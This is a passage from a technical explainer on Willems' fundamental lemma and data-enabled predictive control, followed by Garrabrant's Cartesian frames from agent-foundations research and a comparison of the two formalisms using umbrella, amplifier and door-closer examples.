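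The engineer can now make predictions without knowing the law. Suppose the cabin is at 8 degrees after an hour without heat, and the heater then supplies one unit. Adding the columns for hours 2–3 and 4–5 gives (0, 8, 1, 5), so the cabin will be at 5 degrees. The engineer can also recover the law from the matrix, because only one linear equation, up to a constant factor, holds in all four columns: the first y, minus twice the second y, plus twice the second u, is zero.

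### The fundamental lemma

Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) proved in *A note on persistency of excitation* that this works under certain conditions. Their theorem, now called the *fundamental lemma*, applies to linear, time-invariant systems in discrete time. An input is *persistently exciting of order k* if the Hankel matrix of depth k built from the input alone has linearly independent rows, meaning that no single nontrivial linear equation holds for every run of k successive input values. If the system is controllable, its smallest state has size n, and the recorded input is persistently exciting of order L + n, then the recorded windows of length L span all trajectories of length L that the system allows.

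With m inputs, these trajectories form a space of dimension mL + n, provided that L is at least the system's *lag*, the number of past time steps its equations must include. For the cabin, m, n and the lag are all 1. Windows of length 2 therefore have dimension 3, and the input must be persistently exciting of order 3. The recorded input meets this condition because its three-hour windows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) are independent. Three rows can be independent only if there are at least three columns, so the recording must last at least five hours. In general, it must have at least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 samples.

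If the heater had stayed off, every window would have been a multiple of (0, 2, 0, 1), and the recording would have contained no information about heating. A thermostat with a fixed rule can cause the same problem, because every recorded window then satisfies that rule as well as the plant's laws. The recording therefore shows the controlled behavior, not the plant's own.

Willems and his coauthors found it somewhat surprising that the order of excitation has to exceed the length of the windows. The extra excitation guarantees the result whatever state the system starts in. In the cabin recording above, four hours would have been enough, because the first three columns already have rank 3. But if the cabin had started at the outdoor temperature, the readings would have been 0, 0, 1 and ½. The first three columns would then have been (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, ½), with rank 2.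 The fifth hour adds the column (0, ½, 0, ¼) and brings the rank to 3.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an equation holds in all recorded windows of length L but is not a law of the system. Shifting it by 0, 1, …, n steps gives n + 1 equations that hold in all recorded windows of length L + n. The excitation allows at most n independent equations besides the system's laws, so some combination of the shifted copies must be a law. In a controllable system, this is possible only if the original equation was also a law.

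If a system is uncontrollable, recorded data may not generate all of its trajectories. Suppose the difference between y and u halves every hour, whatever anyone does. If a recording starts with y = u, the two stay equal, so the data fit the law y = u, which is false for other starting points. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) proves that without controllability, the recorded windows still generate every trajectory whose initial state lies in a certain subspace.

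The engineer needs to know only an upper bound on n. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) extends the result from one long recording to several shorter ones, which is useful when a long experiment would be dangerous.

### Data-enabled predictive control

*Model predictive control* is a widely used method in which a computer repeatedly predicts the plant's future from a model, works out the best inputs for the next few steps, applies the first of them and starts again. Coulson and colleagues replaced the model with a Hankel matrix and called the result *data-enabled predictive control*, or DeePC. It works as follows:

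1. Before control begins, record the plant's response to a varied input. Cut the recording into windows, each with a past part and a future part.
2. Look for weights g such that the weighted sum of the past parts equals the latest measurements. If the past part is at least as long as the lag, this fixes the plant's current state without anyone having to calculate it.
3. Apply the same weights to the future parts. Each suitable g gives one possible future, including both the inputs and the outputs.
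4. Among these futures, find the one with the lowest cost that respects all limits on inputs and outputs. The cost usually combines the distance from a target with the control effort.
5. Apply the first input (or the first few), take new measurements and return to step 2.

In the cabin, let the past and future parts each last one hour. After an hour without heat, the cabin is at 8 degrees. The weights that match this past give the futures y = 4 + u. If the target is 6 degrees and the computer minimizes (y − 6)² + u², it sets u = 1, which should bring the cabin to 5 degrees. The computer repeats the calculation after each reading, so the measurements provide feedback. If the next reading is 5, as predicted, it sets u = 1.75. If someone left the door open and the reading is 3, it sets u = 2.25.

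Coulson and colleagues proved that DeePC and model predictive control compute the same inputs if the plant is linear, the data are exact and sufficiently rich, and the model-based controller uses the true model and state. Any advantage of one method over the other must therefore come from noise, nonlinearity or the effort of building the model.

### What noise does

A small measurement error can ruin the method. Suppose the last reading in the cabin is 1.1 instead of 1. The last column becomes (0, 2, 0, 1.1), while a sixth of the first column is still (0, 2, 0, 1). Their difference, (0, 0, 0, 0.1), describes a cabin that warms up without heat. The matrix now has rank 4, so every list of four numbers is a weighted sum of its columns. With the cabin at 8 degrees and a target of 6, the optimizer leaves the heater off, because 20 times the last column minus 8/3 times the first is (0, 8, 0, 6),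 which reaches the target without heat.

This false solution needs large weights, and *regularization* penalizes them. Coulson and colleagues added the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a constant, to the quantity being minimized. With a constant of 0.3, the optimizer gives the faulty column zero weight and chooses u = 0.96, close to the correct value of 1. The constant must be chosen carefully, because errors still affect the choice of u if it is too small, and a large constant distorts that choice even when the data are good.

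They proposed two more remedies. A *slack variable* lets the past parts deviate from noisy measurements but heavily penalizes the deviation, since an exact match may be impossible. A *low-rank approximation* replaces the data matrix with a nearby matrix of lower rank. In their simulations, the penalty on the weights was more reliable than the low-rank approximation, which needed case-by-case adjustment to avoid instability.

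More data help against noise, but every additional window adds a weight to the optimization. *Learning-Based Efficient Approximation of Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2024) identifies this as a computational problem, because the computer has to solve the optimization again at every step. When the data come from a plant under feedback, the recorded inputs are correlated with earlier noise because the controller reacts to it. Dinkla, Mulders and colleagues show in *Closed-loop Aspects of Data-Enabled Predictive Control* that this correlation can affect DeePC's predictions.

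A recent extension of the lemma deals with uncertainty about the trajectory but still requires an exact recording. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) shows that assigning probabilities to the weights generates every probability distribution over the trajectories of a given length.

### What nonlinearity does

The lemma requires that weighted sums of a linear system's trajectories are also trajectories. Even a constant term in the law breaks this property. If a refrigerator in the cabin adds one degree every hour, the sum of two recorded windows counts that heating twice. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 fixes this. According to *Stability, Contraction, and Controllers for Affine Systems*, many predictive controllers for nonlinear plants use such weights, because a nonlinear law is approximately linear with a constant term near any given operating point.

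Some nonlinear systems become linear when one adds variables. Take the laws

x(t + 1) = ½x(t), y(t + 1) = ½y(t) + x(t)² + u(t).

If q = x² is treated as a separate variable, it obeys q(t + 1) = ¼q(t), and all the laws are linear in x, y, q and u. *Koopman* methods, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, look for such variables. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2024) extends the lemma to systems for which finitely many of them are enough to make the laws linear. *Atlas-DeePC* (2026) instead sorts recorded trajectories into clusters, each representing the plant's behavior in one region.

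### Comparisons with models

Coulson and colleagues tested regularized DeePC on a simulated nonlinear quadcopter with twelve state variables. They recorded 214 noisy samples, the minimum the lemma would require for a linear system of this size. The competing controller fitted a linear model to the same data and then applied model predictive control. Over 30 repetitions with different data and noise, DeePC consistently did better on the control objective and violated fewer position limits. The researchers suggested that DeePC does better because it optimizes the model, the state estimate and the control together, but they urged caution about the results.

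Later comparisons are more mixed. In November 2026, *Data-driven current control of modular multilevel converter-based HVDC transmission system* (2026) compared DeePC with an indirect method on a converter for high-voltage direct-current power lines. With the same settings and little noise, both followed the desired current within the limits:

| | DeePC | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Slower, more sensitive to noise | Faster, more overshoot |
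| Total control effort | 6.34 | 7.78 |
| Computing time per step | 268 ms | 1.15 ms |

The converter needs a decision every 0.05 milliseconds, so neither program was fast enough as written. DeePC was more than 5,000 times too slow.

*DeePC vs. Koopman MPC for Pasteurization* (2026) compared DeePC with a Koopman controller by running each for about five and a half hours on a detailed computer model of a pasteurization unit. DeePC's average tracking error was 0.7 percent higher, and it used 6.9 percent more energy. When the outputs were weighted by importance, its tracking error was more than twice as high, but it moved the actuators more smoothly. The test favored DeePC in one respect, because its training data came from the same computer model that served as the plant. In *Data-Driven Koopman Predictive Control for Frequency Regulation of Power Systems* (2026), a Koopman controller achieved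 smaller errors than DeePC with similar control effort.

Whether a model helps also depends on how accurate it is. *Feedback-Linearised Trajectory Tracking via Model-Informed Robust Geometric DDPC* (2026) compared model predictive control, DeePC, and a hybrid of model and data on a nonlinear arm. When the mechanical parameters were exact, model predictive control tracked the reference better than DeePC. When they were wrong, the hybrid beat model predictive control in every paired trial. The hybrid also had a lower median error than DeePC on two of three reference motions, while DeePC was better on the fastest. These results suggest using whatever reliable knowledge of the plant exists and filling the gaps with data, rather than preferring direct methods in general.

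The method has nevertheless spread widely. Recent papers apply it to gene expression and computer network traffic, and earlier ones to quadcopters, power converters and underwater vehicles. It has also been tested outside simulation. *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a controller based on behavioral theory ran a domestic water heater. The controller was quick to install because it needed no thermal model, and it saved energy, but it could not always keep the water comfortably warm.

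### What happened to the symmetry

DeePC adopts Willems's definition of a system but not his symmetric view of control. The Hankel matrix itself does not distinguish inputs from outputs. *The Intrinsic State Variable in Fundamental Lemma* (2025) notes that the weights determine every variable in the same way, whereas state equations compute outputs from inputs. Even the lemma can be applied without naming the inputs if one checks the rank of the data directly. Windows with rank mL + n span the system's trajectories, whichever variables count as inputs.

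The division into inputs and outputs returns when the controller has to act. Sensors supply the past window, an optimizer selects a future, and actuators carry out the part labeled u. This is what Willems called intelligent control, with a recording in place of a model. It also fits his broader definition of control as interconnection, since in the cabin example the procedure reduces to the law u(t + 1) = 3 − ¼y(t), which the controller adds to the law of the plant. But DeePC cannot produce a door closer, because it always produces a list of actuator values.

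### Interconnection from data

Other work does treat data-driven control as interconnection. Maupong and Rapisarda, in *Data-driven control*, start from two recordings. One shows the plant's controlled variables w and control variables c together, and the other is an example of how w should behave. From these they derive a set of laws for the controller, without first dividing the variables into inputs and outputs.

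The method first checks that the plant allows the example, by testing whether the example's windows are weighted sums of windows from the plant recording. It then uses the plant recording to find a matrix that calculates the control variables c from w, and applies this matrix to the example to get a trajectory of c that the controller must allow. If this trajectory is rich enough, the equations that hold in all its windows are the controller's laws.

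In a simulated example with four controlled variables, two control variables and 50,000 samples, the method found the law

c₁(t + 2) + 0.367c₁(t + 1) + 0.033c₁(t) + 0.083c₂(t) = 0,

after rescaling. Calculating the controller from the plant's equations gave the same law. It relates two variables without making either of them the controller's input.

The proofs assume that the recordings are infinitely long and free of noise, that w determines c, and that the hidden behavior is zero, so that c also determines w. They also require the desired behavior to be controllable, which rules out every stable behavior except the zero trajectory. The guarantees therefore don't cover stabilization, the most common task in control.

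The implementability theorem also applies to data. *Stability, Contraction, and Controllers for Affine Systems* points out that when recordings represent the behaviors, an engineer can use linear algebra to test the theorem's two inclusions. The test checks whether the columns of one matrix are weighted sums of the columns of another.

Data recorded from two separate systems can also be combined to represent their connection in series or in a feedback loop, as Pedari, Lee and colleagues do in *Data-Driven System Interconnections and a Novel Data-Enabled Internal Model Control*, though they keep the division into inputs and outputs. *Distributed Data-driven Predictive Control via Dissipative Behavior Synthesis* (2023) designs a network of predictive controllers for a plant made of many connected parts. It uses the behavioral framework partly because the direction of signals in such a plant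 may be unclear.

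## What is a Cartesian frame?

*Agent foundations* is a branch of AI safety research that studies what agents are in general, whether they are people, companies or computer programs. Its counterpart to the controller-plant split is the division of the world into an agent and its environment. Most models start with this division. *Cartesian frames* are a formalism for dividing the same world in many ways and comparing the results.

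### The embedded-agent problem

In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action through a fixed channel, the environment sends back an observation, and nothing else passes between them. A well-known example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI is outside the world it acts on, much as a player is outside a video game.

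A real agent is part of its world. A robot vacuum cleaner can run over its own charging cable and so affect itself by a route that the model's channel leaves out. It also has to fit its map of the house into a computer that is inside the house. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) makes this second limit part of its definition of an agent. The agent is an automaton simulated in a finite part of the environment's state, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

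It is often unclear where the boundary between agent and environment should be. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a program that learns with a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is optimal.

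Agents can also overlap. A sales department is part of a company, and both make decisions. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first of twelve posts by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it is very hard to represent one agent inside another in the standard model.

### A table of possible worlds

Garrabrant's talk slides, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), define a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of ways the environment can be, and · is a function that assigns a world a · e in W to each pair of an option a and an environment e. If A and E are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

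The name refers to Descartes, who thought of the soul as separate from the body, and to the Cartesian product A × E. Within a frame, the agent is as separate from its environment as AIXI is from its own. But the separation is part of the frame, and the same W can have many frames.

Garrabrant's main example is an agent who may carry an umbrella. In the first version, the agent decides without knowing the weather:

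| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

Here ur is the world in which the agent has an umbrella and it rains, and so on. In the second version, the agent knows the weather before deciding, which adds two options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

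This table represents the agent's knowledge only as additional options, with no channel for observations. So an option can be a whole policy, and it can cover years if the worlds are complete histories.

### What the agent can control and observe

An *event* is a set S of worlds, such as "it rains", which is {ur, nr}. Garrabrant defines four properties of events:

- S is *ensurable* if there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every e. In the table, one row lies entirely inside S.
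- S is *preventable* if there is an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e. One row lies entirely outside S.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, there is an option a that acts like a₀ if S occurs and like a₁ if it does not. Formally, for every e, a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a · e = a₁ · e if a · e is not in S.

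An agent who doesn't know the weather can control two events: carrying an umbrella, {ur, us}, and not carrying one, {nr, ns}. Rain is not observable, because an agent who could observe it would have an option that acts like "umbrella" in rain and like "no umbrella" in sun, and the first table has no row (ur, ns). The only observable events are the empty event and W, which are observable in every frame with at least one option.

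In the second table, every combination of a rain world and a sun world has its own row, so rain and sun are observable. The agent also gains two controllable events: {ur, ns}, in which the umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, in which it does not. An agent can therefore control whether the umbrella suits the weather without controlling the weather.

These definitions make it less important to identify the agent's "real" output. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a speaker, whose output could be taken to be either the movement of the mouth or the words. If certain movements always produce certain words, a speaker who can ensure the movements can also ensure the words, so a modeler doesn't have to choose between them.

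Garrabrant's third version adds a column in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world m, so the agent can't prevent any event that contains m or ensure any event that does not. No event is controllable any more, although the agent can still ensure "umbrella or meteor". Deleting the meteor column, an operation Garrabrant calls *assuming*, restores the earlier controllable events. Oddly, the meteor is observable, because all options have the same result if it strikes.

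### Why control and observation exclude each other

If there is at least one possible environment, no event can be both controllable and observable. To see why, suppose an agent that can choose whether to carry an umbrella could also observe whether it carries one. It would then have an option that acts like "no umbrella" if it has an umbrella and like "umbrella" if it does not, which is a contradiction in any weather.

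For the general proof, suppose S is observable and some column e contains both a world a₀ · e outside S and a world a₁ · e inside S. Observability requires an option a that acts like a₀ if S occurs and like a₁ if it does not. If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible, so every column lies entirely inside or outside an observable event. But if S is controllable, one row lies inside S and another lies outside it, so every column contains worlds both inside and outside S.

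The column condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the first umbrella table, rain satisfies it, but the agent lacks the options needed to respond to rain.

In extreme cases, the definitions depart from ordinary language. A bystander with a single option can "observe" every event, because there are no two different options to combine. An agent who chooses both the umbrella and the weather controls every event except the empty one and W, and can observe only those two. To observe an event here means to be able to base one's choices on it, which doesn't require looking at it.

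The definition of observability is also all-or-nothing, as Rohin Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. If an agent who knows the weather loses the option "umbrella only if it is sunny", rain is no longer observable, even though the agent can still carry an umbrella exactly when it rains. An agent can therefore know something that is not observable in its frame, because observability depends on how freely the agent can respond.

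### Swapping the two sides

Every frame has a *dual*, in which the agent and the environment trade places and the rows and columns of the table are swapped. In the dual of the first umbrella frame, the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains. It observes nothing, because none of its options responds to the umbrella. The bystander and the agent who chooses everything are duals of each other.

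The definition of a frame thus does not determine which side has a mind. Shah illustrates this with the atmosphere as the agent and the ice sheets as the environment. The atmosphere may trap sunlight or not, and the ice may melt or not. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure "neutral or hot" by trapping sunlight and can prevent "hot" by not trapping it, but it controls nothing. Shah chose an unnatural example so that readers would attend to the rule itself.

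### Changing the level of description

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) explains how to describe the same choice in more or less detail. Let p map each detailed world in W to a coarser world in V. Applying p to every cell of a frame over W produces a frame over V with the same options and environments.

In their example, someone may ask for chocolate or not, and otherwise gets whatever fruit is available:

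| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | Orange | Apple | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Don't ask | Orange | Apple | Orange | Apple |

If the person values each fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3, the coarser table has the rows (2, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 2). Its first two columns are identical, and so are its last two. Merging each pair leaves two columns, "fruit only" and "fruit and chocolate". Garrabrant and colleagues call two frames *biextensionally equivalent* if merging all duplicate rows and columns makes them the same, apart from labels.

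A coarser description can also change what is observable. Suppose the agent with the umbrella has to check a forecast before using either of the two weather-dependent options, and W records whether the agent checked. No option then acts exactly like "umbrella" in rain and "no umbrella" in sun, because the closest option also involves checking the forecast. Rain is therefore not observable in the detailed frame. If the coarser description V leaves out whether the agent checked, rain becomes observable again. Whether an event is observable therefore depends on the level of detail as well as on the agent.

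### Agents inside agents

Mathematicians already knew these tables as *Chu spaces*, which they study with category theory. The main tool that Garrabrant takes from this theory is the *morphism*, a way of comparing two frames over the same W. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) consists of a function g from A to B and a function h from F to E such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

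The function g translates options forward and h translates environments backward, and either translation leads to the same world. If a morphism exists, the second agent is in a sense at least as strong as the first. For example, leaving every label unchanged gives a morphism from the first umbrella frame to the second. No morphism goes the other way, because the first frame has no option that corresponds to "umbrella only if it rains".

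The first frame is a *subagent* of the second if, for every environment e in E, some morphism (g, h) and some f in F satisfy h(f) = e. Shah's example of a team shows what this means. Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds record only whether anyone presses it. As a team they have two options, "pressed" and "not pressed", and their environment has only one state. In Alice's own frame, Bob belongs to the environment:

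| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | Pressed | Pressed |
| Alice does not press | Pressed | Not pressed |

Each column corresponds to a morphism. If Bob presses, both of Alice's options translate into the team's option "pressed". If Bob does not press, Alice's choice is the team's choice. Alice is therefore a subagent of the team. The team controls whether the button is pressed, whereas Alice can ensure that it is but cannot prevent it.

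A team member is a *multiplicative* subagent, because the team's options are combinations of its members' options. An *additive* subagent faces the same environments with fewer options, as an agent does after making a commitment. If the agent who knows the weather commits to ignoring it, only the first two rows remain, so the uninformed agent is an additive subagent of the informed one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines the two kinds. The larger agent first gives up some options (the additive step), and then part of its remaining choice moves into the environment (the multiplicative step).

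A subagent need not be weaker than the agent it is part of. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), Alice leads a team that must choose between cake and pie. She can choose either one or let Bob decide, and she is a subagent of the team. If she commits to choosing herself, Bob no longer matters and her table becomes the same as the team's, so the team is also a subagent of Alice. A category theorist commented on the post that category theory usually defines a part more strictly, and suggested that the stricter definition might be useful too.

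### Where time comes from

The definition of a frame does not mention time, which Garrabrant wanted to derive, as one might reconstruct the order of moves in a game from a table of the players' complete strategies. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last post of the sequence, gives an example in which two players choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, then Zoe picks the second, then Yosef picks the third.

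Yosef has eight options, because he chooses one of two values for the first digit and one of four ways to make the third digit depend on the second. Zoe can choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. The second digit is not observable for Yosef, because his first digit cannot depend on it. In the column where Zoe copies him, his first digit determines the second.

Garrabrant describes Yosef after his first move by *externalizing* the first digit, which means moving that choice into the environment. Each of the four environments now fixes the first two digits. Yosef has sixteen options, one for each way of making the third digit depend on the first two, and the second digit is observable. Garrabrant proves that each later frame in such a sequence has at least as many observable events as the one before and at most as many controllable ones, so over time an agent gives up control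 and gains the ability to respond to what has happened.

### Limits and later work

Shah welcomed frames as the first nice formalization of a long discussion about where to draw the line around an agent, but warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Frames take free choice as given, describe agency from the inside, and do not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. They also don't limit how large an agent can be compared with its environment, so they address only part of the embedded-agent problem. A modeler can move the boundary and compare the results, but must still decide which parts of the world to treat as choosing.

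Garrabrant also noted that a frame has no goals or probabilities, so it cannot express that an agent maximizes expected utility. Frames also fit poorly with *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, someone may be unsure whether a large number is prime, but no possible world contains the wrong answer. Garrabrant called this a major open problem, and thought that someone more proficient in category theory could greatly improve the framework by rewriting it from scratch. In May 2021, researchers in AI safety and applied category theory met at a summit that grew out of exchanges with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Hirsh reports in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*.

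Garrabrant's next project went further in deriving time. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts from a set written as a product of factors. The four umbrella worlds, for instance, are the product of {umbrella, no umbrella} and {rain, sun}. One variable comes before another if the factors that determine it are among those that determine the other. The weather comes before whether the umbrella matches the weather, because the weather depends on one factor and the match depends on both. The paper links this structure to statistics so that one can infer the order of variables from data. The interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021) introduces the approach with two chess players who each choose moves by guessing the other's reply. The aim is to model such dependencies without first assuming beliefs or agency.

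*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) models agents as Cartesian frames because frames combine benefits of separate and embedded agents. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) reaches similar ideas in a different way. It keeps the fixed channel but defines agents and environments so that swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

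Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference. Their frames include a boundary and also standards for deciding whether a system causes its own actions, has a meaningful goal and adapts to its inputs. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that temperature as its goal, so an observer needs a principle for ruling such goals out. Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of these frames to future work and do not cite Garrabrant's frames.

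## How far do control as interconnection and Cartesian frames agree?

Willems's behaviors and Garrabrant's frames both describe what can happen when two parts of a system interact, and both let the modeler choose the boundary between the parts. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison. Garrabrant's slides list Hutter's model of an agent, Pearl's work on causality, and game theory as the conceptual sources of frames, but don't mention Willems or control theory.

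Applied category theory is the most likely place for a comparison of the two ideas. Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which category theorists study, and Lynch writes that many in the field see Willems as a forerunner, though Willems did not use category theory.

### Bridges from category theory

Fong, Myers and Spivak (2021) come closest, in *Behavioral Mereology* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They adopt Willems's idea that a system is a set of trajectories, and define a part as something that a trajectory of the whole determines, such as the motion of one hand when the whole body moves. What one part does is *compatible* with what another does if some trajectory of the whole includes both. In their model of a bicycle, the wheels turn at least as fast as the pedals drive them, so turning pedals are not compatible with wheels that stand still. In their model of foxes and rabbits,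 any initial number of foxes is compatible with any initial number of rabbits. They call two parts *strongly disjoint* if everything one can do is compatible with everything the other can do.

One part can also restrict another. What one part does *allows* a condition on another if the condition can hold at the same time, and *ensures* it if the condition must hold. Smithe and Gavranović's (2019) blog post *Behavioral Mereology*, about an earlier version of the paper of the same name, gives the example of a rabbit, whose lying still allows a rapid heartbeat and whose strenuous exertion ensures one.

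Fong and colleagues restate several of Willems's concepts in these terms. The controlled behavior contains everything the plant can do that the controller's law allows. The most general solution to a control problem contains everything the controller can do that ensures the desired condition on the plant. A system is controllable if the past of any trajectory is compatible, after some delay, with the future of any other. Their statement of observability seems to have the direction reversed, since Belur and Trentelman define w₂ as observable from w₁ if w₁ determines w₂, not the reverse.

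"Allows" and "ensures" also match the two canonical controllers described earlier, though Fong and colleagues don't mention these controllers. The ordinary canonical controller accepts every control trajectory that allows the target, and the stricter one accepts only those that ensure it, such as the high setting of the two-setting heater.

The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) shows why a common language is hard to find. At a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries, a small group listed every key word and symbol from a talk about regulators. They found that each of them read even symbols such as E × A differently. The post proposes using a categorical theory of systems by Myers to fix the meanings of "system", "interface" and "interaction" before the next workshop. Other ideas, such as "time" and "part of the system", also still needed definitions.

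None of these works connects Willems' behavioral approach to Cartesian frames, so the comparison below is based on the definitions of the two formalisms, except where it cites a source.

### An amplifier as a frame

The loop with a microphone and a loudspeaker makes a convenient test case. The plant's law y = u + d and the amplifier's law u = −ky together give y = d/(1 + k). Suppose an engineer can set the gain k to 0, 1 or 3, and the singer's voice d is either 4 or −4. The gains are the options, the voices are the environments, and each cell contains the resulting sound y:

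| | d = 4 | d = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 4 | −4 |
| k = 1 | 2 | −2 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −1 |

The event |y| ≤ 2 is controllable, because a gain of 1 or 3 ensures it and a gain of 0 prevents it. The event y > 0 is not controllable, because every row contains both positive and negative values of y.

Both formalisms begin with a set of conceivable outcomes, which Garrabrant calls W and Willems calls the universum. In both, an outcome can be a complete history. In the amplifier example, a full outcome is a triple (y, u, d), but the table lists only y. Garrabrant would call this a coarser description of the world, and Willems would now call u and d latent variables.

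Both formalisms also allow the boundary to be drawn in more than one place. If the engineer and the singer act as a team, the same six outcomes form a frame with six options and a single environment, and y > 0 becomes controllable. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* uses Alice and Bob to describe the general step, in which Bob's choices move out of Alice's environment and become additional options for the team. Willems's equations can likewise be grouped in more than one way. In the combined equation for the door and its closer, for example, their masses appear only as a total.

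Frames allow boundaries in more places, though. Garrabrant's later post *Boundaries vs Frames* distinguishes dividing the objects in the world from factoring its set of possible states. Every division of the objects gives a factorization of the states, but some factorizations don't come from a division of objects. Willems's tearing divides objects, since it separates a device from its neighbors at their terminals. Garrabrant also wants to draw boundaries around genes and algorithms, which have no terminals and may exist in many physical copies.

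Neither formalism favors one side. If we swap the rows and columns, we get the singer's frame, in which y > 0 is controllable because singing 4 ensures it and singing −4 prevents it. The intersection of two behaviors doesn't depend on their order, and Willems wrote that a door and its closer play "completely symmetric roles" as mechanical systems.

### A row with no outcomes

Now suppose the engineer can also set k = −1. The two laws then require d = 0, so the new row has no outcome for d = 4 or d = −4. A frame must assign a world to every pair of an option and an environment, so the enlarged table is not a frame.

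Leaving the two cells blank would make every event controllable, which is absurd. A blank row contains nothing outside the event |y| ≤ 2, so the option would count as ensuring that event. For the same reason, it would count as ensuring y > 100 and as preventing both events. Willems's theory has the same problem with irregular controllers, which seem to achieve a goal because they exclude every situation in which they would fail.

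If we add a silent singer (d = 0) as a third environment, the row fails in a different way. With k = −1, the plant and the amplifier both require only that y = u, so every value of y is possible, but a frame must have exactly one world per cell.

We can also describe this requirement in Willems's terms, because every frame is a behavior whose outcomes are the triples (a, e, w) with w = a · e. Here a and e are free together and determine w, so they are inputs and the world is an output. A frame therefore begins with a division into inputs and outputs, which Willems wanted to derive from a system's laws. In his theory, an engineer has to check that such a division exists. For linear systems, the check for blank cells is regularity, which Belur and Trentelman proved to be exactly the condition that keeps every possible disturbance free.

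If the table has no blank cells, Fong and colleagues would say that the gain and the voice are strongly disjoint parts of the loop. But Cartesian frames are more permissive than their theory in one respect. When Alice and Bob can each press a button, you can't tell from the world "pressed" who pressed it, so Alice's choice is not a part of that world in their sense. It becomes one if the worlds also record who pressed.

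A modeler can often fill in blank cells by describing the options differently. Lorch and Tan mention a pendulum next to a region filled with cement. The option "the bob is on the right" has no outcome when there is cement on the right, but "push the bob to the right" always has one, because the bob either swings freely or hits the cement.

In the same way, an engineer in a real hall can turn the knob to −1, and something will happen. To find out what, suppose the loudspeaker responds with a slight lag:

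u' = −u − ky.

For k = 0, 1 and 3, the sound y still settles at the values in the table. For k = −1, the equations reduce to u' = d. If the loudspeaker starts out silent, y = d(1 + t), which grows without limit and is the howl the audience hears. Every cell now has an outcome, so the table is a frame again, but only because the model includes physics that the first version left out.

### When starting states have to match

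The howl depended on how the loudspeaker started. The lag gives the amplifier one state variable, u, so a gain and a voice determine a single trajectory only together with an initial value of u. A frame whose worlds are trajectories must therefore assign the starting states to the agent or the environment. It seems natural to make the controller's starting state part of the agent's option and the plant's part of the environment.

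This works for a regular feedback interconnection, such as the amplifier with a lag. The interconnection can start no matter what the two systems were doing before, so no cell is blank.

It does not work for the door closer. Suppose the door and the closer's arm are both at the closed position when an installer connects them, and each is either still or moving at 1 radian per second:

| | Door still | Door moving |
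|---|---|---|
| Arm still | The door stays shut | No trajectory |
| Arm moving | No trajectory | The door opens by 11 degrees and closes again |

Two cells are blank because the door and the arm move together and so cannot have different speeds. This means that some states of the door cannot be paired with some states of the closer, so the table is not a frame, even though the interconnection is regular.

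Garrabrant ran into the same difficulty without considering control. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, the state of the world is a continuous function on a plane. The agent occupies one region and the environment occupies the rest, but both include the curve where they meet. Since the agent's function and the environment's function must agree on this curve, the set S of world states is not the product A × E. Instead, Garrabrant writes

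S = Σ (A|f) × (E|f),

where the sum runs over all states f of the shared curve, and A|f and E|f contain the states of the agent and the environment that agree with f. Garrabrant calls this a *thick frame*.

Three cells in a row, each containing 0 or 1, illustrate the formula. The agent is the first two cells and the environment is the last two, so each has four states. Their product has sixteen pairs, but the world has only eight states, four with 0 in the middle cell and four with 1.

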